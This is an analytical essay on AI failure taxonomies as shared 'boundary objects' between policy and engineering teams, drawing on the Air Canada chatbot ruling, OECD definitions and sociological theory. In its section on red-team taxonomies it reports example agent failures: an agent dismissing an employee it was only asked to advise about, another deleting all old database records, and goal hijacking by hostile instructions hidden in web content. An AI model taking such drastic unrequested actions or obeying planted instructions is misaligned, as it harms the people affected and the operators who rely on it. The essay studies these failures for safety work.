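# Failure taxonomies as boundary objects between AI safety policy and engineering teams

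## Who classifies AI failures, and what each group needs from the list

A failure taxonomy is a set of named categories for the ways AI systems go wrong or cause harm. Policy teams, the people who write or apply rules on AI in companies, governments and civil society groups, use these lists to decide what to forbid, permit or report. Engineering teams, the people who build, test, secure or monitor the systems, use them to decide what to look for and what to repair. The two groups often use the same list, but they can interpret the same event differently, as a small failure at a Canadian airline illustrates.

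### One wrong answer about a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. Its support chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and wrote to the airline through the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

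In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. To win, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The test does not depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained.

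An engineer would have to start with that. An airline spokesperson quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* said the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available, and the magazine concluded that it was not AI. That conclusion may be too quick, since older chatbots could also use machine learning to match questions to answers. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, raised the possibility of a rule-based system that picks pre-written replies by keyword. If so, the repair is to correct one sentence and add a way to ensure that the scripts change when the fare policy does. If a language model had composed the answer, correcting one sentence would achieve very little. The engineer would want to know which documents the model had to work from, and would try the same question in fifty other wordings.

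A policy officer can leave most of this aside. The relevant facts for the officer are that a company gave a customer false information through an automated channel, the customer reasonably believed it, and the customer lost money. Those facts lead to a rule about responsibility, and perhaps to an internal requirement that a named person keep the chatbot's statements about refunds consistent with the actual policy.

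The event also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that editors compile mainly from press reports. The entry, *Incident 639*, uses the date of the conversation rather than the ruling, includes "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its description, and lists six articles, one of them a 2025 piece about insurance against AI mishaps. It names both Air Canada and the chatbot as developer and deployer, which treats the chatbot as a separate party, a status the tribunal had refused it. Editors worry about who did what to whom, on what date, and whether this is one event or many. If the chatbot gave other passengers the same answer, nobody has counted them. If it used no AI, the entry arguably does not belong in the database.

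### Six groups and their decisions

Other people besides these three use failure categories. The table lists the main groups, the decision each has to make, and what each would want to know about the Air Canada chatbot before making it.

| Group | Decision it takes with a category | What it would ask about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | What to attack next, and which findings to pass on | Which questions make it contradict the airline's policy? |
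| Model developers and product engineers | What to repair, and in which component | Did a script, a source document or a model produce the answer? |
| Company policy staff | What rule to write, and whether to notify an authority | Should it state refund rules at all? |
| Regulators | Which events companies must report, and when to step in | How much did customers lose, and do other firms' chatbots do the same? |
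| Database editors | Whether an event counts, and as one event or several | Was AI involved, and who else got the same answer? |
| Auditors | Whether a company's controls cover the failures it faces | Did anyone check its answers against the policy page? |

Red teaming, probably the least familiar of these jobs, means deliberately probing a system to find how it fails before others do. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, describes "challenges" in which individual testers, sometimes members of the public, run simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Microsoft's red team has probed more than 100 generative AI products. Its account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), stresses attacking whole products rather than testing the model alone, and sets out the team's vocabulary for describing threats. Such vocabularies come from security work, where there is usually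 an adversary. A list built only around attackers would have no place for a customer like Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question in good faith and got a wrong answer.

AI incident response teams, like red teams, have roots in security. Several companies are setting up these teams, and their members often come from security incident response, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), a paper by people who edit and maintain that database.

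Auditors need to compare what a company says about its risks with what has gone wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with corporate disclosures. One of its coding rules distinguishes harm through misuse from harm in the provider's intended use, which includes harm from plain errors. Air Canada's chatbot falls under intended use because its job was to answer fare questions. The distinction matters to auditors because testing before release should catch errors in intended use, whereas misuse calls for user restrictions and monitoring.

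### Harm, incident, hazard, near miss

Most of the shared vocabulary starts from harm. The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also monitors AI incidents in the news. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. It lists four kinds of harm: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these.

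Financial loss counts as harm to property under this definition, so Moffatt's loss of 650.88 dollars qualifies. The monitor's entry, OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), classes the event as an incident because the harm had already happened. An AI system wrote that explanation and also stated in it, without qualification, that the chatbot was an AI system, although the tribunal heard no evidence on that point.

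A near miss falls between a hazard and an incident. It is an event in which luck, not a safeguard, prevented harm. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the three terms with a self-driving car. Cars on sale with a known defect are a hazard. If one fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if nobody is hurt and an incident if somebody is. The OECD's experts later classified near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to judge how close an event had come to causing harm.

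The AI Incident Database defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event", and Paeth and colleagues give as an example its record of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The OECD's definitions make the same event a hazard, so adding the two systems' incident counts together mixes different kinds of events. For harm that has not yet occurred or become known, the database has a separate term, "issue", which its editors plan to align with the OECD's "hazard".

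Severity is the degree of harm. The OECD's scale runs from incident, through serious incident, which involves for example a death or irreversible disruption of infrastructure, to disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious", and the earlier stocktaking shows why. Severity described in words tends to be vague, while severity in numbers requires someone to pick a threshold, and a threshold in dollars means different things in different countries. An older scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which the stocktaking reproduces, has a lowest level for minor expense that is "easily remedied", but Moffatt's minor expense took fifteen months and a tribunal to remedy.

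Cause is even harder to establish. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, and Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody observed what would have happened without it. The evidence is often private, and sometimes it is missing because the logs were incomplete or someone destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

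### What a taxonomy sorts by

The makers of a taxonomy have to decide what they are classifying before they can divide it into distinct categories that people can compare. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that errors, harms, risks and functionality failures are not interchangeable. For example, "wrong refund rule" is an error and "financial loss" is a harm. If a list mixes the two, readers will put Moffatt's case under both or under whichever they notice first.

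The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies of the same incidents. One of them, Goals, Methods and Failures, sorts incidents by cause, recording the system's purpose, the technique it used, and the technical fault that led to the harm. CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy sorts by harm and separates tangible harm, which someone can observe, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. By 2024 annotators had applied the first to 188 incidents and the second to 214, out of more than 750. An engineer can search the cause taxonomy for past failures of systems similar to their own. But Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it misses harms that involve no technical fault, such as those from a convincing deepfake of a politician, where the software did what its user wanted. An official who is worried about elections will get more from the harm taxonomy, though it is much less useful for deciding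 which component to change.

Other lists sort failures by technical mechanism. This has become pressing with AI agents, which carry out actions such as running code or sending messages. An agent might fail, for example, because it reads a hostile instruction hidden in a web page. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares existing repositories, including the OECD's monitor, and finds that most have no explicit field for the mechanism of an agent's failure. The registry requires that field and marks it as missing when public sources do not establish the mechanism. The field is the most useful one for a security engineer, but a consumer regulator could probably do without it.

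Classification can also start with the person harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathers 1,331 publicly reported incidents that involve children. This grouping gives a child-protection authority the population it is responsible for, but on its own it would give a model developer a set of technically unrelated faults. The paper also assigns each incident one primary failure mode and maps failures to harms, so developers can use the collection too. The AI Vulnerability Database similarly offers two views of the flaws it records, one by type of risk and one by stage of development, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

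A repository might try to classify each incident under every taxonomy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently, since categories overlap and serve different purposes, but holds that several taxonomies can work side by side because they answer different questions. This seems right in principle, but in practice somebody has to fill in the fields, and somebody else decides which ones can be left blank.

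The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 reporting criteria, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the submitter, supporting material, how the AI system relates to the incident, severity and type of harm. Links to the training data and the model are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the incident, which an engineer would likely want first. A report can therefore be complete without identifying anything an engineering team can fix. This design is deliberate. The framework's stated aim is to help policymakers understand incidents, most people who report one cannot see inside the system, and national authorities may make more fields compulsory.

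### Sharing a list

The AI Incident Database mainly targets product managers, risk officers and engineers, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), but it also had non-profit participants, who could be expected to see a company's failure differently from the company. Its entries now have titles, but at first they deliberately had only numbers. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that this was partly because corporate and non-profit participants would have struggled to agree on titles. With numbers, people could refer to the same event without agreeing on how to describe it.

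In their OECD paper, Perset and Aranda write that those who develop and use AI "need to use the same terms" for countries to learn from each other's failures, but they let each jurisdiction choose which incidents and hazards to address.

Does a shared list of failures let policy and engineering teams work together, and if so, how? The list may be a boundary object, the sociologists' term for something several groups share that is loose enough for each to adapt and stable enough for all to recognise. It may be an imposed standard, whose meaning one body fixes and the others must follow whether or not it suits their work. Or people may cite the list in a policy but go on sorting failures by their own categories.

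## What sociologists mean by a boundary object

The term "boundary object" comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of a zoology museum by Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology. They asked how people who need different things from the same work manage to do it together. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and other sociologists of science had argued that a scientist or manager wins allies by recasting their concerns to fit his own programme, and becomes a gatekeeper whom everyone else must go through. Star and Griesemer objected that this account describes the process from only one side. Usually several groups are trying to recruit each other at once, and unless they can use force, each has to respect what the others want or lose their cooperation.

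### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She made the zoologist Joseph Grinnell its first director. It was a research museum, with a notice on the front door that there were no public exhibits.

Grinnell wanted to extend Darwin's theory by explaining how changes in the environment drive natural selection. A specimen was of little use to him without a record of where and when it was caught and what the surroundings were like, and he needed such records from the same places over decades. Alexander had little interest in the theory. She saw California's animals disappearing and wanted to preserve a record of them, so she paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. The amateur collectors enjoyed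 the expeditions, cared about conservation and hoped that professional scientists would take them seriously. Backwoods trappers mostly wanted money. Alexander complained in 1911 that it was nearly impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull. The university's administrators wanted prestige and judged the museum by how much Alexander spent on it, which upset her.

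Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standardised methods and boundary objects. The methods came from Grinnell. Students in his course received a handout with instructions to number everything from an expedition in a single series, give the altitude and county of each capture, mind their punctuation, and write full notes even when these seemed worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. An amateur could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory. They explained how to collect but not why, so collectors and biologists never had to settle their differences about the larger questions. Grinnell also had to keep the rules bearable for people camping in rough country and bargaining with farmers.

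The specimens show what a boundary object is. To a collector, an intact and properly labelled animal was the finished product. Grinnell and his colleagues then turned specimens and field notes into lists of the species living in a place, turned the lists into maps of ecological zones, and laid these over maps of factors such as temperature and rainfall to find out what limited each species' range. Star and Griesemer describe such objects as "weakly structured in common use" and strongly structured at each site. The groups only had to share a well-labelled animal, and the collectors could ignore the far more elaborate analysis Grinnell built from it.

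Star and Griesemer conclude from this that people can cooperate without consensus. The groups never had to agree on what the specimens were for, though the museum did depend on some agreement. Everyone accepted the literal task of preserving animals with their labels, and most wanted to save a record of California's nature. Those who didn't share that aim, including the trappers and the university administration, took part because of the money.

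The evidence is also lopsided, because the university's archives hold the papers of the museum's leaders while the amateurs' records are scattered. Star and Griesemer acknowledge a "managerial bias" in their account. The trappers appear mainly in letters from people who were annoyed with them. The evidence that the arrangement suited Grinnell and Alexander is therefore stronger than the evidence that it suited everyone.

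### Four types, and their counterparts in AI

Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, but didn't claim the list was complete. AI has something resembling each type.

A repository is an ordered collection with a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. People can take what they need without negotiating over their purposes. The AI Incident Database is a repository in this sense.

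An ideal type is a simplified description that matches no actual case exactly. Star and Griesemer's example is the species, a concept that describes no particular specimen and is vague enough for both amateurs and professionals to adapt. "Hallucination", the usual name for a fluent but false statement by a language model, is similar. An engineer might narrow it to answers that contradict a source document, while a lawyer might narrow it to false statements that a customer could reasonably rely on.

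Coincident boundaries are common outlines with different contents. The collectors and the biologists both had maps of California with the same state border, but the collectors' maps showed campsites, trails and good places to find animals, and the biologists' showed shaded "life zones". An AI product can work in the same way. Air Canada's engineers and lawyers would have easily agreed on which chatbot they were discussing, but an engineer's diagram of it would show scripts and source documents, and a lawyer's would show what the airline had promised to whom.

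Standardised forms let people in different places exchange comparable information. Each collector filled in the same form for each animal, so Berkeley received usable information, but the form left out anything uncertain or peculiar about the capture. The OECD's proposed framework for reporting AI incidents closely resembles such a form.

A failure taxonomy can combine several types of boundary object. Its categories are ideal types, its layout may become a form, and editors may use it to index a repository. Star and Griesemer expected such mixtures. But this resemblance is weak evidence that a taxonomy is a boundary object, because a list can resemble these types without anyone using it in their work.

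### Flexible meaning is only one component

In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), whose title means "This is not a boundary object!", Star restates the original model as having three components. The first is interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups understand the object differently. The second is the structure of the groups' needs, both for information and for getting the work done. The third is the movement between the loose version of the object and the versions that each group tailors to itself. According to Star, most users of the concept concentrate too much on flexibility and often confuse it with this movement.

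A regulator and an engineer can both endorse "safety" and mean different things by it, but that flexibility alone does not help them do anything. Suppose instead that they share a category called "privacy leakage". The engineer writes 200 test questions based on it, trying to extract personal data from a model. Some answers reveal no single fact about a person but would let a reader work out who the person is. The engineer takes these to the regulator, who has to decide whether the category covers them, and the decision changes both the rule and the next round of tests. This is the movement Star had in mind, and it depends on both people needing the category for their work.

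Trompette and Vinck (2009), in *Regreso sobre la noción de objeto frontera*, also complain that much of the later literature overlooks what they call invisible infrastructure. These are the conventions, standards and habits that an object brings with it when it crosses between groups, and that its users rarely notice. They add that some scholars seem to think calling something a boundary object excuses them from further analysis, and that many reduce many interconnected groups to two worlds with one object between them. A study of policy and engineering teams could easily make this last mistake, since auditors, database editors and others use the same taxonomies.

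Neglecting the infrastructure can also cause practical problems. *Re-examining the concept of boundary object* follows a French university for four years as it introduced a system for managing accounting risks. The university did too little of the supporting work that such a system needs, and the system only partly succeeded. It created new uncertainties, though it was meant to reduce them. The study covers only one medium-sized institution, but a risk management system is closer to a failure taxonomy than a museum specimen is.

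### What happens when someone standardises the object

Star writes in the English version of her 2010 article, as quoted by Samuel Moore, that over time people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", try to control the movement between the loose and tailored versions of a boundary object and to make the two equivalent. If they succeed, the object becomes a standard. Some cases do not fit the standard, and the people who handle them begin to form new boundary objects around them. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, part of an online guide to the concept, describes this as a cycle. Legal definitions of a reportable AI incident are an obvious place to look for this cycle.

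The leftover cases go into residual categories such as "other", "not stated" or "none of the above". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, points out that one such label can cover very different situations. For example, survey totals alone don't show whether a person refused to answer a question out of fear, out of dislike for whoever was asking, or because the question made no sense.

A rule that reserves categories for common cases can also leave important rare ones under "other". The statistical offices of Australia and New Zealand use a common list of occupations, which had 77 categories for occupations "not elsewhere classified" when Star wrote. An occupation went into one of these if too few people did it. Star notes that the prime minister falls into a leftover category under this rule, and a similar rule for diseases would put a rare case of bubonic plague in one. A failure taxonomy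 that reserved its categories for frequent failures would likewise describe wrong answers about refunds in detail and put the first example of a grave new failure under "other".

Star's main example is AIDS. In the late 1970s Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer previously found mostly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in younger and otherwise healthy men in San Francisco. Many were gay, and an early name for the condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". This category described the first patients doctors had noticed and made others harder to recognize. Patients who did not fit it, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained a puzzle for several years. Most health officials also took years to acknowledge that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends, many of whom did not know the risk.

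The episode also affected the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that most countries use to record illnesses and causes of death. Doctors, insurers and epidemiologists use it for different purposes. The edition that came into use in 1979 had no code for AIDS because nobody had yet identified the disease, and American health agencies added one only in 1986. Until then, anyone counting AIDS deaths had to look for them under other codes.

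This classification is a central example in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book by Star and the historian of science Geoffrey Bowker. They observe that the list distinguishes the accidents typical of rich countries more finely than those typical of poor ones, so it records some people's deaths better than others'. Few people who read a mortality table think about this. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an earlier page of the online guide, summarises the book as arguing that people absorb a classification until it seems natural, and forget that particular people made it in particular circumstances.

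Bowker and Star say the concept works best for groups that are roughly equal. They give the example of weights and measures that colonial governments imposed on their subjects. Everyone used these measures, but they were not boundary objects, because the subjects had no say in them. A regulator's list of reportable failures, backed by fines, may be closer to the colonial measures than to Grinnell's specimens, although much depends on how freely companies can interpret the list.

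### Different words, different meanings, different interests

Even roughly equal groups can fail to work together, for several reasons. In *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, Paul Carlile (2002) studied four departments of a company that depended on each other to design and make a high-volume product. He describes knowledge as "localized, embedded, and invested" in each department's practice. People have put effort into what they know, so they stand to lose if a colleague's solution makes it useless.

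Carlile distinguishes three levels of boundary. At the syntactic level, people use different words, and a common vocabulary may be enough. At the semantic level, they use the same words with different meanings, so they have to learn what the others mean. At the pragmatic level, they understand each other but want different things, so somebody has to change what they do and give something up.

An AI company could meet all three over a single report. Its security engineers may say "vulnerability" where its policy staff say "risk", and a glossary would fix that. Both may use the word "incident", but the engineers mean a breach of their systems and the policy staff mean harm to a member of the public. This difference takes longer to discover because each side thinks it has understood the other. They may also agree on all the definitions and still argue about whether a particular failure was an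 incident, because an incident would require the policy staff to notify an authority and the engineers to postpone a release.

In their literature review *Boundary Objects in Information Science*, Huvila, Anderson and colleagues (2016) report that Carlile matched different objects to these levels. Repositories suit the syntactic level, standardised forms and methods suit the semantic level, and the pragmatic level needs objects such as models and maps, which people can use to work out a new arrangement. If this is right, a list of failure categories should help most with differences in wording, somewhat with differences in meaning, and least with conflicts of interest. A taxonomy probably won't settle a disagreement between a policy team and an engineering team about delaying a release, though it might clarify what they disagree about.

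### Is everything a boundary object?

By April 2016 the museum study had more than 6,300 citations on Google Scholar. Huvila and colleagues list things that scholars have since called boundary objects, including cancer, gender, water, rooms, musical scores and group affiliations. They complain that it has become too easy to call almost anything a boundary object, and that doing so is of little use unless it helps explain how the thing works.

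In a 1997 message to an academic mailing list, *some thoughts on boundary objects*, Star wrote that people had often asked her what is *not* a boundary object. She answered that the concept is most useful at a middle scale, for fairly long-lasting arrangements between communities. She saw little point in applying it to a sentence spoken once or to something as large as world peace. Huvila and colleagues add, following her later work, that treating a single word as a boundary object seldom yields much insight. By this standard, the word "hallucination" is too small by itself, but a taxonomy that defines it, gives examples and places it among other failures is about the right size, provided that people keep using it.

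This reply is sensible but not fully satisfying, because Star judged the concept by whether it is useful to the analyst, and an analyst who has chosen it will usually find it useful. Anyone who claims that a particular list is a boundary object needs a stricter standard and has to say beforehand what would show the claim to be false.

Other critics say the concept makes cooperation look more innocent than it is. In *The politics of boundary objects*, Isto Huvila (2011) examines archaeological reports, which pass between groups with conflicting interests. He argues that people use such documents to gain authority over other groups, and that making or reshaping a boundary object is always a bid for dominance. In *Innovation and Knowledge Sharing Across Professional Boundaries*, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) study brokers, who carry knowledge between groups and often choose which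 object the groups will share. Some choose an object that balances the parties, while others choose one that lets them control what the parties do. On this view, a study of a failure taxonomy should give equal attention to the person who picked it.

Defenders can point out that the original study considered power. Star and Griesemer name coercion, silencing and the imposition of one group's view as other ways of dealing with conflicting views, and in a footnote they thank an anonymous referee for making them consider the limits of cooperation. They also predict that rules of method will fail if they merely impose one group's vision. Bowker and Star take power further into account by restricting the concept to fairly equal partners.

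The museum does not meet that restriction very well. Alexander hired and dismissed the staff, and Grinnell sought her approval for expeditions. Collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to follow Grinnell's rules. Perhaps it matters more whether the weaker party could refuse. An amateur collector could stay at home, and a trapper could presumably find another buyer, so Grinnell had to keep his demands reasonable. Huvila's "always" seems too strong for a case like this. His argument is more convincing where one side cannot leave, as is often true of engineers whose employer has adopted a taxonomy and of companies subject to a reporting law.

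Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, notes that the usual examples of boundary objects, such as forms, maps and grades, already have a standard structure, and asks how groups without such a structure get started. Huvila and colleagues report that she watched people design a museum exhibit in a disorderly process, using drafts and other materials to push against existing boundaries as well as to bridge them. Some AI failure taxonomies may still be at this stage. It is too early to call a taxonomy a boundary object while policy and engineering teams are still arguing over the draft.

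### Four tests for a failure taxonomy

Most of these difficulties come from looking at the object and neglecting what people do with it. The original definition and Star's later correction suggest four questions about use. The first is whether each group uses the taxonomy in its own work, since Star and Griesemer require a boundary object to meet the information needs of every group that shares it. The second is whether the shared version is looser than the versions each team works with, since they describe boundary objects as weakly structured in common use and strongly structured in local use. The third, from Star's correction, is whether people move between the shared and local versions. The fourth is whether the teams can work together before they agree on what the categories mean, since the concept was meant to explain cooperation without consensus.

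| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does each group use it in its own work? | Engineers choose tests by it, and policy staff write rules by it | One team cites it only to satisfy the other |
| Is it loose in common use and detailed in local use? | The teams share a broad category, and each keeps a more exact version | Everyone must apply one fixed definition, or nobody ever makes the category exact |
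| Do people move back and forth between the two forms? | A test result changes the shared category, or a new rule changes the tests | Each team's version develops separately, and nobody compares them |
| Do they cooperate without first agreeing on its meaning? | Joint decisions go ahead while definitions differ | Work stops until one definition prevails |

A list passes or fails the tests for particular groups at a particular time. One that connects a company's red team with its policy staff may be useless to an outside auditor, and one that passes today may fail once a regulator has fixed its meaning. The online guide makes both points about boundary objects in general. Huvila and colleagues also cite a distinction by Natalia Levina and Emmanuelle Vaast between objects that managers designate as bridges and objects that become bridges in use. A company's announcement that it has adopted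 a taxonomy is evidence that somebody has designated it as a bridge, but not that it has become one in use.

Someone determined to defend a taxonomy as a boundary object could count any result as support, treating disagreement over how to classify a failure as flexibility and agreement as proof of a common identity. Some disagreement is compatible with a boundary object, especially when it follows the line between the groups and each side can explain what it needs the category for. Random disagreement within a single team suggests that the category is too vague even for local use. Vagueness can do harm. Huvila and colleagues describe research by Lynn Westbrook and Jeanine Finn on agencies that deal with intimate partner violence. The agencies had different priorities and understood the problem differently, so their policies could fail to connect, with serious consequences for survivors.

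Failure taxonomies would not be boundary objects if the evidence mostly showed one body fixing the categories and others complying. They would then be imposed standards, which may still be useful. They would also not be boundary objects if teams named a taxonomy in their documents but sorted failures by their own private lists. The hardest case to detect is one in which the teams cooperate and share a list, but the cooperation depends on a colleague who has worked on both sides and explains each to the other. If the work would continue without the list but stop if that colleague left, the list does not connect the teams.

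## Taxonomies written by red teams and safety engineers

A reader can learn from a taxonomy who wrote it, for whom, and what they decided to count. Those choices limit its use, because a list of attackers' actions and a list of harmful replies leave out different things. Reading a taxonomy doesn't reveal whether two teams depend on it or on a helpful colleague.

### Five lists and what they count

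Five published taxonomies give a fair idea of the range. Microsoft's AI red team made one for AI agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) set out version 1.0, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) announces version 2.0. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The newest edition is 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026), and *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security training company CyberDefenders, gives counts for the May edition.

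The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists risks in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its AILuminate benchmark around a set of hazards. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), a study of AI agents that work in teams, introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

| Taxonomy | Main readers | What it counts | Categories | Version |
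|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, agents | Engineers, security and safety staff, governance staff | Ways an agent system can fail | 27, plus 7 added in 2026 | 2.0, June 2026 |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Security staff | Attackers' goals and ways of reaching them | 16 goals, about 101 techniques (May 2026) | 2026.07 |
| NIST, AI 600-1 | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Risks to manage | 12 | July 2024 |
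| MLCommons, AILuminate | Model developers, buyers and standard-setters | Hazardous replies from a model | 12 | 1.0, December 2024, with languages added since |
| MAST | Researchers and developers | Breakdowns in the record of a team of agents | 14 | 2025 |

The Microsoft white paper arranges its 27 failure modes in a two-by-two grid. A failure is "novel" if it arises only with agents and "existing" if other AI systems already had it. One novel failure occurs when a malicious agent joins a group of legitimate ones. The grid also separates security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society.

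The line between safety and security is hard to draw. In one of the paper's examples, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. Bryan and colleagues call this "excessive agency" and classify it as a security failure, though nobody attacked the system. In another example, an agent that has to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the old ones to make room. They classify this as a safety failure, though losing data is clearly a loss of availability, which is a security concern. In a company that sends safety and security reports to different teams, the classification would determine which team reads the report.

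Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the blog post that accompanied version 1.0, recommends that engineers consult the taxonomy while designing an agent and that security and safety staff use it to plan tests before launch. Governance and risk staff are offered an overview of how these systems fail rather than a task to carry out.

Version 2.0 goes further in the same direction, as all seven new categories concern attackers. They include goal hijacking, where hostile instructions redirect an agent's aim, and capability disclosure, where an agent gives away details of how it works. The announcement gives advice to operators, builders, red teamers and security engineers, but not to governance staff. Microsoft calls the result "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", but it also tells red teamers that the seven new categories should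 be mandatory, which makes the taxonomy a checklist for them as well.

ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is what an attacker wants at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of getting it. Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders, and the other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a maturity label for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" if a red team has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in an actual incident. The label could help policy teams tell a laboratory result from a current threat.

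The catalogue grew from 112 entries in September 2025 (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques) to about 170 by May 2026. Another training company, EC-Council, gives 170 techniques in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), while CyberDefenders gives 101, because EC-Council includes the sub-techniques. A company that promises to test against every ATLAS technique therefore has to say which version it means and whether it counts sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so any version the company names will soon be out of date. They thank 16 contributing organisations, mostly banks and technology or security companies, along with a hospital operator.

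NIST's 12 risks are much broader, ranging from help with chemical and biological weapons to environmental damage. Some are not failures in the ordinary sense, since a model that uses a lot of electricity may be working as its makers intended. The profile pairs the risks with just over 200 suggested actions, all voluntary.

AILuminate is far narrower. It assesses whether a single reply to a single prompt breaks a written standard on hazards such as hate, defamation or child sexual exploitation. MAST's categories describe what went wrong while a team of agents was doing a task, such as an agent repeating a step, withholding information from another agent or stopping too early. Trained annotators agreed well when they applied these categories, and a programmer can use them directly. MAST doesn't record who was harmed by a failure, so a regulator can't use it to identify victims.

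### From a policy clause to a published figure

A failure category changes form several times inside a company before anyone outside sees a number for it. Suppose an AI company's policy forbids its chatbot from giving personal financial advice.

Nobody could label thousands of replies using only the policy's sentence on financial advice, so someone writes a guideline that adds decisions the clause left open. It might say that telling a particular user which share to buy counts as advice, that explaining what a bond is does not, and that comparing two pension plans counts if the user has mentioned their age and savings. The guideline often omits the reason for the clause, which might be customer protection or the company's lack of a licence to give advice. A labeller who doesn't know the reason will struggle with any case the examples don't cover.

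Labellers then apply the guideline to, say, 10,000 replies, with three people judging each one. If only two of the three see a violation, the reply is still labelled a violation in the training data. Policy staff might have learned from the disagreement that their guideline was unclear, but it is lost unless someone keeps the individual judgements. The labels also depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as whether "pay off your credit card first" is financial advice or common sense.

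Engineers train a classifier on these labels. It gives each new reply a score between 0 and 1, and the product blocks replies that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose the chatbot gives a million replies a day, of which 1 per cent break the rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the harmless replies, which makes 9,000 correct flags and 39,600 false ones. At 0.8, it catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent, which makes 7,000 correct flags and 4,950 false ones. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether catching another 2,000 violations is worth blocking another 34,650 harmless replies. This is a policy decision, but it looks like a technical setting, so an engineer may well make it alone.

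The published figure depends on the classifier's threshold. If the company publishes the share of replies that its classifier flagged, it will report 4.9 per cent at the lower threshold and 1.2 per cent at the higher one, for the same chatbot on the same day. If it instead publishes the share of replies that broke the rule and got through, it will report 0.1 per cent at the lower threshold and 0.3 per cent at the higher one, which makes the lower threshold look better. A regulator who receives one of these percentages without the threshold and the guideline can't determine what the clause meant in practice.

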